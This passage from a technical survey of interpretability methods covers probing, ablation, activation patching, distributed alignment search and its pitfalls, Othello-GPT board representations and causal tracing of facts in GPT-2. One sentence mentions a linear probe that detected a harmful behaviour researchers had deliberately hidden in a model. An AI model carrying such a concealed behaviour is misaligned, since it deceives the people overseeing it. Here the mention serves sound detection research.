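A more powerful probe might find what a simpler one misses, but it could also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 combinations of model and task. In ten of them, adding a certain vector to the activations made the model perform the task, but applying the unembedding to its intermediate states did not reveal the answer. A non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of these ten cases, and no decoder in the study recovered it in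 the other five. The non-linear probe also produced six apparent successes that the paper discounts because the probe did well on a control task too.

A probe may also fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong thing. To find which day comes two days after the day after Monday, a network might add one and two, then jump three days ahead without working out Tuesday. A probe for Tuesday would then fail, but one for the number three might succeed. The researcher may also be looking in the wrong place, such as a token position that the network does not use for this calculation. Even in the right place, a state that a probe decodes poorly may still have an important effect on the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied image networks trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the states at the objects' positions strongly influenced the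 network's count, although probes could decode the count from those states only weakly. In the final layer, probes decoded the count well, but the states at those positions no longer had any effect on it.

### A hypothesis about where to intervene

For some purposes, being able to decode information is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a simple linear probe that detected almost perfectly when a model was about to show a harmful behaviour that researchers had deliberately hidden in it. Such a probe is useful as a warning even if the signal it reads is only a by-product.

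Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses about how a network reaches its answer, then testing them by intervention. Suppose a probe for Texas works on unseen cities, beats its controls and does not mistake Tulsa for a Texan city. The researcher then has a layer, a token position and a direction to try. She can also make a testable prediction that the network will output "Sacramento" for Dallas if she replaces the pattern for Texas with the one for California.

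## What intervening on a network's internals can and cannot show

If a researcher alters an internal state during a run and the network's output changes, that state can affect the output. She could not establish this with a probe. Any further conclusion depends on whether she removed the state, added something to it or replaced it with a state from another run.

### Removing a state

In an ablation, the researcher overwrites a state with something uninformative, such as zeros, random noise or the state's average over many prompts. The average is often the safest choice, because an activation that normally stays close to 5 might have odd effects at 0. If the network fails at a task after the ablation, it needed the state for that task in the causal sense.

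Barez and colleagues measure necessity by the share of performance that the network loses:

necessity = 1 − (performance after ablation) / (normal performance)

If a network normally names the right state capital for 80% of cities but for only 20% after an ablation, the necessity of the ablated components is the share of normal accuracy lost, 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. The recommended comparison is to ablate an equally large random set of components, because damage to any large part of a network tends to worsen its performance.

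Knowing that a state is necessary for a task reveals little about what the state represents. A network that names capitals also needs the components that process the word "capital", and ablating a whole early layer may make all its answers wrong. Barez and colleagues therefore also measure specificity, which is the effect on the task of interest divided by the total effect on that task and a set of control tasks. If an ablation lowers performance by 30 percentage points on capitals, 5 on arithmetic and 5 on translation, its specificity is 30/40 = 0.75.

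A state is sufficient for a behaviour if inserting it produces the behaviour. In a stricter test, researchers leave one set of components alone, replace everything else with activations from a reference run, and measure how much of the performance remains. A state can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. If a network holds two copies of "Texas" and can use either one, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. If later layers have to combine a state for Texas with a state for "capital", both are necessary but neither is sufficient alone. According to Barez and colleagues, the components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour are rarely a small set that is both necessary and sufficient, and they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

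### Adding to a state or replacing it

Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations. For example, a researcher can average the network's states over many prompts about California and subtract the average over prompts about Texas. If adding the resulting vector makes the network answer "Sacramento" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the vector's direction can influence the answer. Steering is useful for controlling a network, but it is weak evidence that the network normally uses that direction, because the researcher chose both the direction and the size of the change. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

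Activation patching avoids arbitrary strengths by using a state that the network itself produced on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the procedure with famous landmarks:

1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the activations of one component, such as an MLP layer.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the recorded ones.
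3. Check whether the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If copying a component's activation from one prompt's run into another's changes the second answer to match the first, the component carries enough information, in this context, to produce that change. That information could be the city, but it could also be the identity of the landmark. For example, replacing the whole residual stream at the landmark's name before the first layer would amount to editing the prompt, so the new answer would not show that the network had already worked out the city.

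A patch can also have a partial effect. Suppose the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is −4 on the Colosseum prompt, 6 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, and −1 on the Colosseum prompt after patching. The patch has recovered (−1 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 30% of the difference, although the output is still "Rome". Researchers who count only changed answers would miss this effect.

### An interchange intervention on a sum

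An interchange intervention is a patch that tests a precise claim about what a state represents. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it forms a state encoding the sum of the first two, then adds the third. She records this state while the network computes (2 + 3) + 4 and inserts it while the network computes (1 + 1) + 4. If she is right, the output should change from 6 to 9, because the network now adds 4 to 5 instead of to 2.

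This pair of sums is a poor test on its own, because 9 is also the answer to the sum she recorded. A state that encodes the final answer would produce it too. If she records the state on (2 + 3) + 7 instead, the possibilities separate:

| What the state carries | Output for (1 + 1) + 4 after the swap |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| First number only | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| Second number only | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 |
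| Final answer | 12 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 |

An output of 9 is now strong evidence, because neither sum equals 9. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted output.

The swap shows that the state determines the sum, but even perfect accuracy would not show that the network has already added 2 and 3. The state could carry the two numbers separately and leave the addition to later layers, and the result would still be 9. Checking whether 2 + 3 and 4 + 1 leave the network in the same state would help distinguish these possibilities.

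A related method, causal scrubbing, tests whether the output stays the same when the hypothesis implies that it should. For example, if only the sum matters, replacing the state for 2 + 3 with the state for 4 + 1 should not change the answer.

### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these tests is called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for research on network internals, because that research might otherwise produce "just-so" stories unconnected to how a model works. The theory describes an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. The hypothesis about the adding network has one intermediate variable, *S* = *a* + *b*, and an output, *y* = *S* + *c*.

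The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching state in the network. For swaps between inputs, this means that

*N*(*x*; *h*<sub>S</sub> ← *h*<sub>S</sub>(*x*′)) = *A*(*x*; *S* ← *S*(*x*′)) for all inputs *x* and *x*′.

The left-hand side is the network's output on *x* when the state *h*<sub>S</sub> is set to its value on *x*′. The right-hand side is the algorithm's output after the same swap of *S*. Stricter definitions also cover values of *S* that no input produces, but these are hard to test.

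This is a much stronger requirement than giving the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the model's, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show the difference with transformers they built to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and compared it with the correct order, while others counted to detect duplicates, and all of them got at least 96% of the lists right.

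A network can pass the test of causal abstraction without implementing the proposed algorithm. Sun and Toneva describe passing as necessary but not sufficient, and cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that several algorithms can fit one network. The adder that has not yet added its first two numbers is a simple example.

### Learning which direction to swap

It is rarely obvious which activations to swap, because a network may spread a variable over many of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, learns where the variable is. It uses a matrix *W* to rotate the state *h* into new coordinates, swaps a few of these coordinates with those from another input, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts *W* so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible, while the network's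 weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure the accuracy on held-out pairs of inputs.

Suppose the adder's state consists of two activations, and later layers compute the answer as −0.2 times the first plus 1.4 times the second. The state is (−2, 4) on (1 + 1) + 4, which gives 6, and (−2.6, 8.2) on (2 + 3) + 7, which gives 12. Replacing only the first activation in the first run with its value from the second run changes the output from 6 to 6.12, and replacing only the second changes it to 11.88, so neither activation encodes the sum of the first two numbers.

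The direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8) does. Along it, *v* · *h* is 2 for the first state and 5 for the second. To swap along this direction, one adds the difference times *v*:

(−2, 4) + (5 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.2, 6.4)

The output is now 0.04 + 8.96 = 9, as the hypothesis predicts.

DAS depends heavily on the pairs of inputs it learns from. If the third number were 4 in every pair, the direction (−0.14, 0.99) would work just as well. But it mixes the sum of the first two numbers with the third number, so a swap along it from (2 + 3) + 7 gives 12 instead of 9. Researchers would discover this only if they varied the third number.

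### A swap can open a pathway that is normally dormant

Makelov and colleagues found that such a search can succeed in the wrong place. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three activations, (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first activation therefore has no effect on the output, and the second could have one but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

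Now suppose the input is 1, and someone swaps in the state for 5 along a direction that mixes the first two activations equally. The first activation differs between the two inputs, so the swap changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had replaced the signal in the third activation. But the swap left the third activation unchanged and changed the second from 0 to 2. The direction passes the test because the first activation varies with the input and the second can affect the output, although neither does both.

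Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model can complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that it does this partly by tracking whether that name comes first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to find a direction in that MLP that seemed to encode the name's position. They also found one in the residual stream just after layer 8, and compared how much different swaps reduced the model's preference for the right name.

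| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that does not affect the relevant later computation. In the MLP, removing this part eliminated most of the effect, and swapping all the activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the three swaps had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers.

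Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection is somewhat persuasive for the three-activation network. Makelov and colleagues concede that in rotated coordinates, the suspicious direction is the one that carries the signal. But they reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

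A direction that works only because it includes a part the rest of the network doesn't use should not count as the place where the network stores a variable, whether or not "illusion" is the right word. Researchers can check for this problem by removing the disconnected part and by swapping the whole component. They can also work in the residual stream, where the problem is less likely because every update at a token position passes through it.

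### States that the network never produces

An intervention can also create a combination of activations that no input would produce. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a network's states for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods, including DAS, and all three shifted states away from those that inputs naturally produce.

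Patching a network into an unnatural state is often harmless. If later layers respond only to whether an activation is positive, changing it from 2 to 3 doesn't matter. The unnatural state is a problem if it produces the expected output through a mechanism that the network never normally uses.

Grant and colleagues construct such a case with four activations and two classes, A and B. Inputs in class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs in class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer has three units, and the network outputs "A" if any is active. One unit is active only if the first two activations add up to more than the last two, which never happens on a natural input.

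To steer from B to A, one adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two activations now add up to 1 and the last two to 0.5, so the normally silent unit becomes active and the network answers "A". The answer changes as intended, but we learn nothing from this about how the network recognises class A. Grant and colleagues also show that a patch that seems harmless in the contexts tested can still change the output in others, and nobody can test every context.

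To remedy this, they add a penalty to DAS training. For each swap, they average the network's states over natural inputs on which the variables have the values that the swap is supposed to produce. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched state and this average. In the adding example, the target for a swap of 5 into (1 + 1) + 4 would be the average state on sums such as (2 + 3) + 4 and (4 + 1) + 4. The patched state (−0.2, 6.4) already meets this target, because it is exactly the state that the example's formula gives for (2 + 3) + 4.

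A small penalty brought the patched states of a 7-billion-parameter language model closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues also trained DAS on the penalty alone in an artificial task with ten classes. The distance between natural and patched states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes not used to find them, which is a good sign because a direction the network really uses should carry over to new cases.

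The remedy reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A small shift can still activate a normally inactive mechanism, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones. The evidence of improvement on new classes also comes only from simple artificial tasks. But researchers can at least report how far their interventions move the states, and steering with large multipliers deserves more suspicion than swapping states between similar inputs.

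### A flexible enough map can match almost anything

DAS normally looks for a variable along straight directions. A network might encode a variable in a more complicated way, which DAS could look for by replacing the rotation *W* with a more flexible reversible function. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, allowing any reversible function makes every algorithm for a task match every network that solves it, so the test cannot distinguish between those algorithms.

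Three of the assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network solves the task, and that it has enough activations in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. The other two are that different inputs lead to different states at every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that produces it. These assumptions are plausible for many networks. Together they imply that a state contains the whole input in some form. A complicated enough function can in effect recover the input, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose a state that makes the network output that answer. The function then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

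Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the same task of completing a sentence with the right name. With a flexible function, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also matched the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which had not learned the task either. For a larger model, accuracy with a flexible function was nearly perfect throughout training, while accuracy with a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

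In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs both matched or both differed. Rotations gave high accuracy in the early layers but much lower accuracy in the third. This difference seemed to show where the network kept the results of the two comparisons. With flexible functions, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where those results were kept.

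A probe that learns the task itself poses a similar problem, and a control with random weights helps in both cases. Testing the function on new inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible function failed on the new names. Their theorem guarantees that a matching function exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

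Most researchers allow only rotations. This makes a positive result more informative, but it assumes that networks encode variables along straight directions. A linear probe mostly could not read the answers of Saurez and colleagues' division network, which is one reason to doubt that networks always do so. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view in the case of the names, but say they cannot justify it formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

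### When other components compensate

All three problems can make a state look more important than it is, but ablation can make a state look less important. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that when researchers ablate one component of a large language model, later components that are normally inactive can take over. GPT-2 Small, for example, has backup attention heads that behave much like the ones that copy the right name. An ablation may therefore have little effect even though the network was using the state.

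Researchers can also ablate the suspected backup. If accuracy stays at 90% when either component is missing but falls to 20% when both are, the network needs at least one of them. Another option is path patching, which changes what one component passes to another along only one route. This makes it easier to see what the first component contributes before other components compensate for the change.

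Swapping a state is often more informative than removing it. In the program with a backup table, overwriting the memory slot changes the answer, but removing it does not. Swapping can also fail, because changing a state's value can activate a backup, and the swap may not reach copies elsewhere. If the adder averaged two copies of the first sum, swapping 5 into one copy would give (2 + 5)/2 + 4 = 7.5 instead of 9. That is still clearly different from the original 6, so a partial shift can be evidence that the state is used even if the predicted answer does not appear.

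### From correlation to a predicted change

The evidence that a network represents Texas when it answers the question about Dallas can therefore have very different strengths. From weakest to strongest, a researcher might find that:

1. A probe identifies Texan cities that it was not trained on. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.
2. Steering along the probe's direction changes the answer. The direction can affect the output, perhaps only at strengths that never occur naturally.
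3. Ablating the state makes the network worse at naming capitals, and does more damage there than on control tasks or than a random ablation of the same size. The network needs something in that state, which might be Texas or something correlated with it. If the ablation has no effect, the network may have a backup.
4. Patching in the state from a prompt about the capital of Oakland's state changes "Austin" to "Sacramento". The state carries enough to change the answer, but it might stand for California, for Oakland or for "Sacramento" itself.
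5. Patching in the state from a prompt about the governor of Oakland's state also produces "Sacramento". This is the answer to neither prompt, and a state that stood for the governor's name would not produce it. To separate California from Oakland, the researcher can patch the same state into a question about which county Dallas is in. A state that stood for Oakland should produce "Alameda", whereas one that stood only for California should not.
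6. The predicted changes also occur with cities, wordings and questions that played no part in finding the state. They do not depend on a disconnected direction, the patched states stay close to natural ones, and the same search fails on a network with random weights.

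## A test case: board positions in networks trained on game moves

Researchers have run many of these tests on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. They know the exact board position after every move, so they can check whether the network represents it. They still disagree about whether the results show a network that keeps track of the board or a collection of rules of thumb. Related networks have failed tests that a system that understands its domain well should pass.

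### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, with four discs already in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. For example, if C4 is black, D4 and E4 are white and F4 is empty, Black can play F4, which turns D4 and E4 black. If C4 were white, these discs would not make F4 legal. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times.

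In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The input did not indicate that C4 is next to D4, or that discs flip. The network was trained only to predict the next move, not to win, so looking ahead had no obvious benefit. The chess network that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* does appear to look ahead.

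On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%. The network therefore can't just be looking up memorised move sequences, but it could still be looking up memorised positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

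They also trained a network on about 140,000 championship games, and its top predicted move was illegal 5.17% of the time. "Othello-GPT" below means the network trained on random games unless stated otherwise.

### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. At the network's best layer, a probe with a hidden layer misclassified about 1.7% of squares, roughly one per board. The same kind of probe misclassified at least 25% on a network with random weights, so the probe had not simply learned the game on its own. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares even on the trained network.

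To test whether the network used this information, the researchers chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different state for it. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer because those layers could still use unedited information about the board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour.

If the network uses the board, its predictions should then fit the edited position. For a position with ten legal moves, for example, Li and colleagues took the network's ten highest-scoring moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 edits, these errors averaged 0.12, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made before the edits. On 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without editing.

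The strongest evidence comes from the boards that legal play cannot reach, because the network cannot have memorised which moves they allow. An edit can work by activating a mechanism the network does not normally use. But the edits had to produce the right set of moves on a thousand different boards, which would be a remarkable coincidence if that mechanism had nothing to do with the board.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy for the decoding result. In it, a listener that cannot see the board keeps calling out legal moves, and you find that it has a grid of two kinds of seeds showing the exact position. The edits are like swapping one seed and hearing the calls change to match.

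Researchers usually call this grid a world model, but in the terms used here it is a state representation. It is also an intermediate representation, since the input is a list of moves and the output is a score for each possible next move.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT if the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, the probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, whereas with "black" and "white" it never exceeded 75%. The earlier failure of linear probes, which had suggested that Othello-GPT encodes the board in a complicated way, was due to the choice of labels.

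A weighted sum cannot easily convert one set of labels into the other, even though both describe the same boards. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Working this out is like detecting whether two numbers match, which a linear probe cannot do. Empty squares do not pose this problem and make up about 53% of the total, so a probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%, close to what Nanda and colleagues found.

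The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the more elaborate method. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction gave an average of 0.02 errors. The network also encodes which discs the last move flipped, and subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs shifted the predictions towards those for a board where it had not flipped.

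However, Othello-GPT does not always seem to work out the board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues applied the unembedding to each layer to find where the legal moves were first correct, and used their probes to find where the board was first correct. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when they required only the squares that make each move legal to be correct. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so simpler cues could be enough to predict them.

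Yet edits to the network's represented board still worked in the second half of the game, averaging 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without editing. The represented board can therefore influence the network's predictions even where the network may not need the whole board to make them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms contribute, or that early layers make a rough prediction and later layers use the board to refine it.

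In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the network is also least reliable late in the game. They added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves, rather than checking only its top prediction. Averaged over 1,000 games, this total is low at first but reaches 7.1% by move 58. A linear probe can distinguish legal from illegal moves, and can tell apart moves to occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves made out of turn. But Cao and colleagues did not edit the directions the probe found, so their results do not show that the network uses them to check legality.

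### Many local rules

A person would work out the board by starting with the four initial discs and updating the position one move at a time. Othello-GPT cannot do this within one run because it has only eight layers and up to 60 moves to process.

In 2024, researchers who had reverse-engineered parts of the network described it as a "bag of heuristics". One example is a neuron that activates when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the internal state towards "yours" for B4, C4 and D4. This is often right, because a move to A4 may have flipped those discs for the opponent. But the neuron also activates in some positions where B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct the mistake. Its rule also doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, such as one row down, as a general rule would.

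The group found similar neurons that turn a position into legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 distinct patterns of discs can make a move legal. About three quarters of these patterns matched a neuron in layers 4 to 6 almost perfectly. Ablating such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so the network does not depend much on any one of them. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is a useful shortcut because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

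The researchers conceded that they could not rule out a single compact algorithm alongside these rules. Critics replied that any fast parallel computation looks like many local checks when its internal steps are examined. Even a short program that loops over all the squares runs as a series of small checks. In a transformer, if the board is complete only at layer 5, a later token position cannot use it until layer 6, which is too late to help compute its own board by layer 5. The later position has to work from partial information about earlier positions, and rules that are usually right are a natural way to do so.

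These objections explain why the network might use many rules, but not why it learned separate ones for different rows. Still, the rule about A4 changes the network's internal board, so it is evidence of how the network builds a representation rather than that it lacks one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) combines the two accounts. It looks for neurons that follow rules about the board, and describes a network that first updates its internal board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

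### Different routes to the same state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious challenge in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They argue that predicting legal moves is a poor test of whether a network has recovered the structure of a game. In a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and play that continues until the board is full, a program that chooses columns at random without any information about the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

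Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole sequences. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both. They sample 30 continuations after one list and check whether the network gives every move in them a probability above 1% after the other. A single failure gives the pair a score of zero. If two lists lead to different positions, some continuations are legal after only one of them. A second test measures how many of these continuations the network also allows after only that list.

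They applied both tests to Othello networks and to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. One taxi network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of intersections, and another from random routes. They also sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn or move with another valid one, to force a detour. In the table, a perfect network would score 1 on the first two measures and 100% on the others.

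| Network | Same state | Different states | Valid without detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

The taxi network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of intersections 97% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations in 91% of cases. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced one turn in ten, the network reached the destination by a valid route only 8% of the time.

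They also tried to draw the map implied by the directions from the network trained on random routes. The map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Adding errors at the same rate to correct directions gave a map much closer to the real one, so random errors do not explain the result.

The same network failed the first test for half of the states, yet 97% of its routes remained valid even when detours replaced half of its turns. The test is strict enough that a network can score low on it and still work when circumstances change.

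The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed almost perfectly, though people often cite this work against the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board. The championship version failed. There was already a sign of this in the earlier probes, which at their best layer were wrong about 9.4% of its squares, or about six per board. Training on expert games probably exposes a network to few of the odd positions that random moves produce.

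### From orbits to forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask what a network carries over to a new task. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from geometric patterns, but Isaac Newton explained them with forces and could then solve other problems. In Newton's law, the force between a planet and the sun is

*F* = *GMm*/*r*<sup>2</sup>,

where *M* and *m* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

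Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits that obey Newton's law of gravitation. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in new solar systems. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. Its answers were poor, and the formula they fitted to those answers bore no resemblance to Newton's. Different samples of solar systems produced different formulas.

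The inductive bias probe is a general method that, despite its name, does not decode activations. For Othello, researchers roughly do the following: they randomly label every possible board 0 or 1, train the network further on a few labelled games, and see how it labels the rest. They repeat this with many random labellings. A network that relies on the board should always give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, but often give different labels to games that lead to different boards. The Othello networks instead tended to group positions by which moves were legal.

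This grouping makes sense for a network that has to predict legal moves, and it does not show that the network lacks a representation of the board. Further training may use whatever information is easiest to read near the output, which here would be the legal moves.

The orbit result is harder to dismiss, but it also concerns what a network learns readily from a few new examples. It does not rule out a force encoded in the activations that the extra training failed to use. The simplest explanation is that the network did not need a force to predict orbits, since Kepler predicted them without one. More data of the same kind may not help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the failure, reports that forces did not emerge even after training on 20 billion tokens.

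### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we specify what each network represents and in which situations. Three of the Othello-GPT researchers later defined a world model, in 2025, as something a simple function can read from a network's internal states. To exclude trivial cases, Li and colleagues add that such a model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input, and "emergent" only if none can read it from the output.

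Only part of Othello-GPT's board seems to meet the first condition, that a representation be learned. Whether a square is empty does not count as learned, because one can check whether the square appears in the list of moves. A disc's colour does seem to count, because it depends on every flip after the disc was placed, and no weighted sum of the moves fully captures those flips. The board also seems to be emergent, because many different boards allow the same moves. The editing experiments show that it is also causal.

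The network's model of the board is not what Li and colleagues call causally complete, because the board alone does not determine the output. They say the network combines this model with brittle heuristics. But the definition does not restrict how a network gets from the moves to the board, so hundreds of local rules satisfy it as well as one general rule would.

The difference still affects how we should expect the network to play. If it has separate rules for different corners, it would presumably play badly in a corner missing from its training games, whereas a player with a general rule would not. The network's representation of the board may be more uniform than the rules that compute it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate probes for each square ignore the fact that squares and colours are distinct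 concepts, and reports a structure that the separate directions share.

Freeborn's account in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) fits this mixture. On his view, a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles connect the model to the target, and the model supports reliable predictions. Such understanding comes in degrees. He expects trained networks' understanding to be "fractured", meaning that it is spread over fragments that each work locally, and that it often uses variables unlike the natural ones.

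By this standard, Othello-GPT has a strong understanding of which moves are legal, and the mapping from its activations to "mine" and "yours" connects its model to the board. Its rules for particular squares are a good example of fracture. The "mine" and "yours" code is not fractured, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players and these labels fit them better than black and white do. The orbit network has some understanding of where a planet will go next, but the evidence suggests that it has no understanding of the force on the planet.

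The championship network may have what Li and colleagues call a local world model, which works only in a limited range of situations, such as games between experts. The taxi network trained on shortest routes could be similar, but the evidence is weaker. A probe can read the current intersection from its activations, but Vafa and colleagues did not edit that information to see whether the next turn would change.

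## How language models recall facts, in one step and in two

Researchers can calculate the correct Othello board after every move, but nobody has a list of the internal states a language model should pass through when it names a capital. So they began with questions that need only one fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the internal states that matter most when GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

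1. Run the model normally and record its internal states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes it answer wrongly.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one state to its value from the normal run.

The effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, regained 8.7 of those points. States just before the answer also had strong effects, as expected. The effect at the subject's name was a new finding. The state there cannot depend on the words "is in downtown", because they come later in the prompt.

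Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Restoring only their output at the subject's last token regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a pattern that identifies the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

They tested this by editing the weights. On their account, a weight matrix *W* in an MLP works as a memory that turns a key *k*, which identifies the subject, into a value *v*, which encodes its properties. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, one needs a new matrix that turns the same key into a new value *v*\*. In simplified form, this is

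*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*<sup>T</sup>/(*k* · *k*).

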